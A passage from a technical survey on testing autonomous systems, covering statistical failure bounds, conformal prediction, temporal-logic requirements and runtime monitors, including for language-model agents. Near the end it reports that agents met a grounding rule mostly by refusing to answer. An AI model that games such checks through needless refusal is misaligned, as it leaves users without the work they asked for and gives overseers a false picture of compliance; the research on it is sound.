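where Z is the average of the weighted results, V is their variance and W is the largest possible weight. If the sampler concentrates on the right region, V is small and the bound is tight.

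They tested this on a simulated car with adaptive cruise control, which collides in 0.845 per cent of runs. As the number of runs N grew, the gap between the weighted bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for the ordinary binomial bound shrank in proportion to 1/√N. For a quadrotor with a true failure rate of about 1.37 per cent, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38 per cent with weighting and 1.43 per cent without. Weighting helped less there, partly because the learned failure region missed some failures.

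At 95 per cent confidence, the last term of the weighted bound is always more than 8.6/N, compared with 3/N for the zero-failure bound. Ruling out a failure probability of 1 in a billion would therefore take more than 8.6 billion runs, even if none failed. The weighted bound is most useful when failures are common enough to find but too scattered or infrequent for ordinary sampling to measure well.

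### Reaching rare failures in steps

Rare-event simulation needs far fewer runs to produce an estimate because it approaches the failure gradually. *Subset simulation*, a standard technique, splits a rare failure into a sequence of nested events. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes how each event is fairly likely once the previous one has occurred.

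Robustness can define the steps. Suppose one run in ten comes within 5 metres of a pedestrian, one in ten of those comes within 4 metres, and so on through six steps, ending in a collision. The collision probability is 0.1^6, or 1 in a million, but the program has to estimate only six probabilities of about 10 per cent. A few thousand runs may be enough, whereas ordinary sampling needs millions.

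Cross-entropy sampling can estimate rare failures in a similar way if it targets a series of increasingly rare regions and corrects the result with importance weights. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), the estimates become less stable when failures occur in several separate regions. TaxiNet's failures occurred in separate regions, at the intersection and at the start of the runway.

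*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) applies importance sampling to simulated racing cars and to a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. According to the paper, the method can fail if the sampling distribution does not cover the nominal one well. A step-by-step search has a similar weakness. If it follows near misses with pedestrians, it may never reach a crash caused by a sudden software fault, because no near miss leads up to the crash. The resulting estimate would be too low, and the results would not show the error.

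### Conformal prediction for robustness values

A pass-or-fail result omits a run's robustness, the margin by which it met or missed the requirement. Conformal prediction uses these margins to calculate a lower bound that the next run's robustness will probably exceed. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains the method, which relies only on ranking the robustness values.

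Suppose an engineer has the robustness values of 99 random runs and plans one more. If all 100 runs come from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 5 per cent chance of being among the five lowest. The new run therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of matching or exceeding the fifth-lowest of the 99 values. If that value is 0.4 metres, the engineer can expect the next run to satisfy the requirement with at least 0.4 metres to spare.

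A limit at probability 1 − δ needs at least (1 − δ)/δ runs, which is 19 for 95 per cent and 999 for 99.9 per cent. The 999 runs are about a third of the 2,995 that the zero-failure bound needs, but the guarantee is weaker because the probability is an average over all the sets of 999 runs that the engineer might have drawn. For a particular set, the chance that the true probability is below 99.9 per cent can be as high as 0.999^999, or 37 per cent. The zero-failure bound reduces this chance to 5 per cent.

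*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) proves that the two methods are closely connected. SAVER's 2.25-metre limit, for instance, is the largest deviation in 126 runs, so by the ranking argument the next run stays within it with an average probability of at least 126/127, or 99.2 per cent.

For the ranking argument, 600 measurements from one run do not count as 600 independent samples, because moments within a run depend on each other. An engineer could set a separate limit for each of the 600 moments, but to keep the total error at 5 per cent, each limit would need at least 11,999 runs. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026), a study of power grids, instead takes the worst value from each run, so that each run is one sample and 19 runs can be enough.

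Conformal prediction can also supply error bounds for use in a proof. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses it to bound a network's perception error, then computes the states the vehicle could reach with errors of that size. The method calculates separate bounds for different regions of the state space, because a camera may blur more at high speed, for example. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and a small racing car with lidar, this produced much smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time. The final guarantee is statistical, but the method does not need a model of the camera.

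### When conditions change

A monitor that predicts robustness while the vehicle is moving can also use a conformal limit. The engineer measures by how much past predictions overestimated the true robustness, and subtracts an allowance based on those errors from each new prediction. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a safety controller takes over when the lowest robustness in the predicted range is negative.

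The allowance is reliable only if the new conditions resemble the old ones. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) trained a simple network to estimate a satellite's orientation from synthetic images and set error limits that should hold 90 per cent of the time. On real photographs of a model satellite, the limits held for only 21 to 38 per cent of images in soft light and 9 to 15 per cent in harsh light. The network gave no sign that anything was wrong. A better network might lose less accuracy, but its limits would not be guaranteed on real images either.

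Researchers have proposed three main corrections:

- **A larger allowance.** The engineer assumes a maximum difference between the old and new distributions and widens the limits to match. In an experiment in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), only the method with this correction reached its target of 80 per cent.
- **Weights.** Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, weight each earlier run by how much more or less likely it is under the new conditions. This is the same ratio as in importance sampling, but they have to estimate it from data, and it cannot help with conditions that never occurred before.
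- **Continuous adjustment.** The monitor widens its limits after each wrong prediction and narrows them slightly after each correct one.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use the third method to predict collisions of simulated racing cars. The permitted error rate δ(t) changes after every prediction:

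δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ × ( δ − e )

Here e is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target δ of 0.05 and a step size γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.0095 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every 19 correct predictions, whatever the conditions. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the shift was too large for ordinary conformal prediction and the larger-allowance method, but continuous adjustment kept its guarantee.

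That guarantee covers only the long-run average, so many misses could still occur together just after conditions change. The monitor also needs feedback soon after each prediction on whether it was right. Lin and colleagues assume the monitor has the true positions of the car and all obstacles, which would not be available in a car with a faulty camera.

### Three verdicts on aircraft taxiing

Three results on camera-based taxiing appear to contradict each other. The VerifAI tests found many failures, the proof that used a generator showed that the aircraft stays on the runway, and SAVER could not confirm that the aircraft steers accurately.

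| | VerifAI tests | Proof with a generator | SAVER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Boeing's TaxiNet | a small network similar to TaxiNet | a TaxiNet benchmark network |
| Images | simulated, with varying daylight, cloud and rain | generated, based on one 200-metre stretch | simulated, with noise in every pixel |
| Start | up to 8 m and 30 degrees off, anywhere along 2,000 m | up to 11 m and 30 degrees off | 5 m and 10 degrees off, at one point |
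| Requirement | within 1.5 m from 10 to 30 seconds | within 10 m throughout | within 1 m after 100 m, with 90% probability |
| Result | 55.2% of runs passed | proved if the initial heading error is reasonably small | not confirmed |

The requirements alone account for much of the difference. An aircraft that settles 2 metres from the centreline violates the requirement in the VerifAI tests and exceeds SAVER's 1-metre limit, but it easily satisfies the requirement in the proof. SAVER's scenario limit of 2.25 metres is also well inside the runway.

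The 9.1 per cent of VerifAI runs that left the runway are a more serious discrepancy, but they involved Boeing's network and conditions outside the proof, such as the intersection with another runway. SAVER and the proof use the same speed and steering rule and may use the same network, but their images differ because the generator does not add independent noise to each pixel.

If conditions changed, the individual failures that VerifAI found would still be real failures of the simulated system, although they might become more or less common. The 55.2 per cent success rate and SAVER's limits would no longer apply. Even a small change can invalidate such a limit. For example, random tests might show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs but leave out fog, which occurs in one real run in 100. If the system always fails in fog, its real failure rate could be about 1.1 per cent, 11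 times the limit.

The proof does not depend on how often each condition occurs. If the aircraft starts near the edge of the runway more often than expected, the result still holds for every starting state the proof covers. The proof does not cover new kinds of images, such as the same runway after rain.

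## Building a testing pipeline from requirements: what the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases in the table range from a gearbox model to a real car. In each, somebody wrote a requirement, decided which conditions could vary, and ran a program to find violations or rule them out.

| Case | Requirement | Environment | Search | Result | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
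| Automatic transmission (S-TaLiRo) | MTL | Simulink model, any throttle signal | simulated annealing | 97 of 100 searches violated the first requirement | counterexamples |
| Simulated car (Sim-ATAV) | STL | Webots scenes | covering array, then annealing | 67 collisions in the 195 array tests | counterexamples |
| Object labels (STPL) | STPL | recorded drives | none; a monitor checks each recording | inconsistent labels in 17 of 21 recordings | violations in recorded data |
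| Car and traffic cones (VerifAI) | MTL | small changes to one Scenic scene | active samplers | a crash after the network confused an orange car with the cones | counterexamples |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | MTL | Scenic program in X-Plane | random sampling | 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs passed | counterexamples and a failure rate |
| Real car (GoMentum) | MTL | digital twin, then a test track | 1,294 simulated tests, seven repeated on the track | 6 violations in 23 track runs | counterexamples on a real car |
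| Taxiing with generated images | a region to avoid | GAN based on 200 m of runway | every cell of a grid | the aircraft stays on the runway if its heading error starts reasonably small | proof about a model |
| Taxiing with noisy images (SAVER) | 90% chance of finishing within 1 m | simulated images with pixel noise | 381 random runs | not confirmed | statistical guarantee |

The search method largely determines which conclusions a result can support. TaxiNet's random runs give an estimate of its failure rate, but Sim-ATAV's covering array does not. The choice of logic matters less, because MTL or STL would be enough for most rows and only the STPL case needs a more expressive logic.

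Together, the cases suggest a nine-step pipeline, though none covers every step: identify a hazard, state a requirement, write it as a formula, model the environment, search for violations, triage them, repair the system, keep the violations as regression tests, and monitor the system in use.

### From a hazard to two formulas

Suppose a delivery robot travels at 10 m/s and could hit a person in its path. It sees people up to 25 metres ahead, brakes at 5 m/s² and must stop at least 2 metres short of them. These numbers fix how long it may take to react:

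- braking distance: 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m
- distance left for reacting: 25 − 2 − 10 = 13 m
- time left for reacting: 13 / 10 = 1.3 s

If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, perception has 1.0 second. The system requirement is

□( speed > 0 → gap ≥ 2 )

where the gap is the true distance in metres to the nearest person in the robot's path. Without "speed > 0", anyone who walked up to the parked robot would violate the requirement. The perception requirement is

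□( appears → ◇[0,1] □[0,2.3] detected )

where "appears" is true at the moment a person in the path comes within 25 metres. The robot has to detect the person within a second and keep detecting them for 2.3 seconds, which is the 0.3-second brake delay plus 2 seconds of braking. This assumes that the robot releases its brakes when it loses track of a person. If it kept braking after a single detection, a weaker formula would be enough.

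The robot stops in time if the perception formula holds, the brakes work as stated, and the person stands still. But many violations of the formula are harmless. At 6 m/s, perception could take 2.9 seconds and the robot would still stop 2 metres short. Tuncali and colleagues combine component and system requirements in R4 for this reason.

### What fog breaks

Suppose fog cuts the robot's view to 15 metres. After the 2-metre margin and 10 metres of braking, it has 3 metres left, which it covers in 0.3 seconds. The brakes take that long to engage, which leaves the network no time to detect a person.

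In fog, the assumption that the person is visible from 25 metres fails. Whether the perception formula reveals this depends on when its clock starts. The version above starts the clock when the person is 25 metres away. The fog hides the person for the first second, so a network that then needs 0.8 seconds to detect them violates the formula. An engineer might retrain the network, even though no network could meet the deadline with any time to spare.

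If detection time is measured from when the person becomes visible, as in Sim-ATAV's requirement on timely detection, the same network passes, even though the robot still hits the person at about 7.7 m/s.

It is safer to state the assumption as a requirement of its own:

□( visibility ≥ 25 )

A violation of this formula can be repaired differently, by slowing the robot down. With a 15-metre view and a 1.3-second delay, the robot can travel at up to 6.6 m/s and still stop 2 metres short.

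A search will find none of this unless the environment model includes fog. For this robot, a Scenic program might vary the visibility, the light, the slope, the person's clothes and movements, and the robot's speed. Each range in the program is also an assumption, so a reviewer who knows the streets should check it.

### Formulas that nothing can violate

Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to translate English requirements. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One respondent wrote

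◇[0,30]( speed > 100 → □[0,20] speed > 100 )

No run can violate this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment, which is enough for "eventually". If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, the implication is true at the start because the speed stays above 100 for the next 20 seconds. The formula needs "and" instead of the arrow.

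The team's program checks formulas for mistakes like this before simulation. It checked 87 formulas that volunteers drew in a graphical tool. Five were always true or could never be true, nine contained a redundant part, and five contained a part that did not affect the verdict. Checking one formula took 11 hours, but others took seconds.

A tester learns nothing from even a sensible formula if its trigger never occurs. Dokhanchi and colleagues ran S-TaLiRo on the transmission model and counted the runs without a trigger.

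| Requirement | Runs in which the trigger never occurred |
| --- | --- |
| After a shift from second gear to first, the car does not return to second for 2.5 s | 1,989 of 2,000 |
| After a shift into first gear, the car stays there for 2.5 s | 1,994 of 2,000 |
| If engine speed never exceeds 4,500 rpm, road speed stays at or below 85 for 10 s | 97 of 307 |
| Within 10 s, road speed reaches 80, and from then on engine speed stays at or below 4,500 rpm | 1,996 of 2,000 |

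The delivery robot met a person in only 11 of the 2,000 random runs, so only those 11 tested the first requirement. Even if it passed all 11, its failure rate when it meets someone could still be 24 per cent. A test report should therefore state how many runs triggered each requirement as well as how many passed.

The printed formulas in this study also contain errors. The fourth is

◇[0,10]( speed ≥ 80 → □[0,30] engine speed ≤ 4500 )

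which again has an arrow where the English has "and". In the version of the model that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use, the car starts at rest. The implication is then true at time 0, so no run can violate the requirement.

The first formula has a mistaken time bound, possibly a misprint. It forbids second gear during the window [0, 2.5], which includes the present moment, when the car is still in second gear. As printed, every run that triggers the formula violates it, however long the car then stays in first. Starting the window after the shift would fix this.

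### Missing assumptions about other people

The delivery robot's calculation assumes people stand still. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 5 metres in the 3.3 seconds the robot needs to react and stop. This is 3 metres more than the 2-metre margin, so the robot hits them. To stop 2 metres short of this person, it would have to detect them within 0.57 seconds.

In other situations, the robot cannot stop in time. At 10 m/s, braking alone takes 13 metres, so the robot cannot avoid a collision if someone steps out from behind a van 12 metres ahead.

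An engineer could add an assumption to the formula so that it applies only to people who come into view at least 25 metres away. The robot would then pass every test with a van, because the assumption is false in those runs. The new formula is useful for finding perception errors, but the hazard remains, and someone still has to decide how fast the robot may drive past parked vans.

### How often people get formulas wrong

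In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students and researchers on linear temporal logic, which has no time bounds. The students had taken classes on it, and the researchers had all used or studied it. When they translated English into formulas, 47 per cent of the students' answers and 28 per cent of the researchers' were wrong. Both groups did better when translating formulas into English, with about a quarter of the students' answers and 15 per cent of the researchers' wrong.

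The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always" (□). Without its outer □, the robot's perception formula would apply only at time 0. If nobody appeared at that moment, the robot would pass the test regardless of what happened later.

Reading a formula carefully may not reveal such errors. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people sets of constraints for a team playing capture the flag on a grid and asked them to judge whether every plan that met the constraints would win. With three answers to choose from, they were right 45 per cent of the time on average. They tended to approve the constraints, so they did worst on those that allowed the team to lose.

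People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Rewriting the formulas in English made no significant difference. The task is harder than checking one requirement because it involves imagining every plan the constraints allow, but finding a loophole in a safety requirement takes the same skill.

An easier check is to run the formula on a few short traces whose verdicts are obvious. For the robot, steady detection from 0.8 seconds should pass, while steady detection from 1.2 seconds and a one-frame detection at 0.5 seconds should both fail. These three traces would expose a missing inner "always" or a deadline typed as 10 seconds. A missing outer "always" would show up only in a trace where the person appears some time after the start.

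### Translating plain language with language models

Language models can write the formula, but they also make many mistakes. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, built a benchmark of 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese. Most involve a calculation. For instance, a requirement to exceed 10,000 feet at 200 knots or more within half an hour becomes

◇[0,1800]( altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89 )

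in seconds, metres and metres per second. The team trained a model with 4 billion parameters to call small programs for such conversions, and compared it with larger general models.

| Model | Exact match, English | Correct on human check, English | Correct on human check, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% | 51% |
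| GPT-5.4 | 22% | not checked | not checked |

Exact matching counts a correct formula as wrong if it is written differently from the reference answer, which explains why Claude's score doubled when people checked the answers. They checked only 100 answers per language, so differences of a few points mean little. All three models got about half the formulas right, though more recent models may do better.

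Scores are higher on DeepSTL, an older benchmark whose sentences mostly follow a fixed grammar. A simpler version of ReasonSTL scored 81 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66 per cent. Two specialised systems, RESTL from 2026 and KGST from 2025, scored 60 and 45 per cent.

At these rates, a generated formula is a draft that someone has to check. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, pair each formula with an explanation written by the model and suggest drawing the formula as a timeline. But the explanation could repeat a misreading of the requirement, and the English versions in Siu and colleagues' experiment did not help much. Traces with known verdicts seem a better check, provided a person chooses the verdicts before seeing the formula.

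### Coverage

A pass means more if the tester knows why the run passed. Dokhanchi and colleagues find out by replacing one part of the formula with "false" and checking whether the run still passes. The delivery robot's system formula holds whenever the robot is standing still or the gap is at least 2 metres. A robot that never leaves the depot therefore passes every test by standing still, so the test suite needs a second requirement, such as reaching the customer within 20 minutes.

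Covering arrays and Halton sequences improve coverage of the conditions, but only for parameters included in the environment model.

### When to stop testing

An engineer can calculate in advance how many random tests are needed to rule out a given failure rate. The same calculation can show whether the list of known failures is nearly complete. Suppose the team lists every kind of failure it has seen and then runs 299 new random tests. If none fails in a new way, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that unlisted kinds of failure occur in fewer than 1 run in 100. The team has to fix the number of tests beforehand, because anyone who keeps testing will eventually get 299 runs in a row without a new kind of failure.

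Deciding when an active search has gone on long enough is harder. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) ran S-TaLiRo on models of a fuel controller, a wind turbine and a steam condenser. Each model had one version with a traditional controller and another with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. For each requirement, they ran 30 searches of up to 300 simulations each.

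On average, 26.25 of the 30 searches found a violation with the traditional controllers and 18.25 with the learned ones. According to the paper's text, S-TaLiRo found violations of seven of the eight requirements with the traditional controllers and five with the learned ones, but the counts in the paper's table are eight and six.

Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that S-TaLiRo is less effective at finding faults in learned controllers. But nobody knows how many faults each controller has, so the learned ones may simply violate their requirements less often.

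An engineer could tell these explanations apart by planting a fault. For example, they could delay the delivery robot's detections by a second whenever the person wears grey and the light is low, then run the usual search. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. If it finds the fault quickly, it can probably find others that are about as common.

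### Triage, repair and regression tests

The two formulas help sort the delivery robot's failures. If a run violates both, the engineer can repeat it with the person's true position in place of the network's estimate. If the robot then stops in time, perception caused the failure. If a run violates only the system formula, the cause is more likely the planner, the brakes or an assumption that failed, for example because the person was walking. A run that violates only the perception formula may have been harmless because the robot was moving slowly, so it is worth repeating at full speed.

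Each confirmed failure should become a regression test that the team runs on every new version. The images used in that test cannot also go into the training data, because the network could learn those particular images without learning to handle the situation they show.

Splitting the images at random doesn't solve this, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. A better method is to write a small Scenic program for each kind of failure, such as people in grey at dusk, and use different streets and people for training and testing. Even then, a team that repeatedly picks the version with the best test score gradually fits the system to the tests, so it should keep one set of scenes unused until release.

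The regression tests should also include ordinary scenes, since retraining on counterexamples made one version of TaxiNet worse overall. Some tests need several runs to catch intermittent failures. If the robot fails a scene half the time, it has only a 3 per cent chance of passing five runs in a row.

### Monitors in use

Once the delivery robot is on the street, it has no access to true positions, so a monitor cannot check the perception formula, but it can check the assumptions. The robot can estimate visibility from how far away it can still recognise kerbs and signs, and limit its speed to 6.6 m/s when it can see only 15 metres. It can also check that the brakes respond within 0.3 seconds.

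Researchers who monitor language-model agents have the same problem with missing information. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checks recorded attacks on such agents against temporal rules and concludes that a monitor's value depends as much on what the record contains as on what the formal language can express. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) lets a rule query a tool's current state, such as whether a customer's order can still be changed. The equivalent for the robot is a second sensor that does not depend on the camera.

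Test results can also guide a monitor. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) divides a robot's workspace into small cubes and scores each by its association with failed runs. The robot can then stop and ask for help when a failure seems likely. It gets no warning in places where the tests found no failures.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent's trace is a list of the tools it called, with the inputs and results of each call. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules about such traces in a form of temporal logic. One example is that every search must eventually lead to a citation:

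□( search → ◇ cite )

The tests covered seven models and 12 kinds of task, with 360 runs per model. The tasks used simple arithmetic tools, and each had rules about which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs. The table shows four of the models. Compliance is the weighted share of rules that a model followed, where 1 means all of them. The last column shows results with a monitor that blocked each call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it.

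| Model | Correct answers | Ordering checks passed | Compliance | Compliance with warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 62.2% | 0.909 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 15.3% | 0.735 | 0.823 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 11.9% | 0.596 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 68.6% | 0.874 | 0.829 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave mostly correct answers but passed few of the ordering checks. Testing only the answers would have missed this. Ordering failures matter when the order of steps is a safety requirement, for example when a medical agent must check for drug interactions before recommending a treatment.

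Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. A stricter monitor, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, gave three of the models their lowest compliance, probably because they had no chance to recover.

The monitor could enforce only some of the rules. A search without a citation does not break the rule above until the run ends, because the citation could still come. Elkoussy and Perez check such rules after the run. Adding a deadline would let a monitor detect a violation earlier.

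They also found that agents could satisfy one rule without doing anything useful. The rule required every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in the output of some tool. When instructed to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the larger models followed the rule more often, but mostly by refusing. A refusal passes because it contains no names, file paths or numbers to check, just as the delivery robot passes by staying in the depot.

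Elkoussy and Perez then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, with compliance as half of its reward. On two kinds of task that they left out of the training, correct answers rose from 7.7 to 46.2 per cent and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. This is good evidence that the model's learning carried over to new kinds of task, although the test had only 39 examples and the tools were artificial.

### What standards and regulators ask for

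ISO 21448, the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A typical case is a camera that works as designed but cannot detect objects through fog. The 2022 edition requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios, and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Falsification helps to find hazardous scenarios, but developers need other evidence, such as random tests and road experience, to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

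UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. It also requires developers to track measurements, while the product is in use, that could show the argument is wrong. For the delivery robot, one such measurement would be how often visibility falls below 25 metres while the robot is travelling at full speed.

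The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists or works alongside people. The agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and keep training, validation and test data separate.

None of the three requires temporal logic. A formula can make a safety claim precise enough to test, but the developer still has to justify the numbers it uses, such as the robot's 25-metre view.
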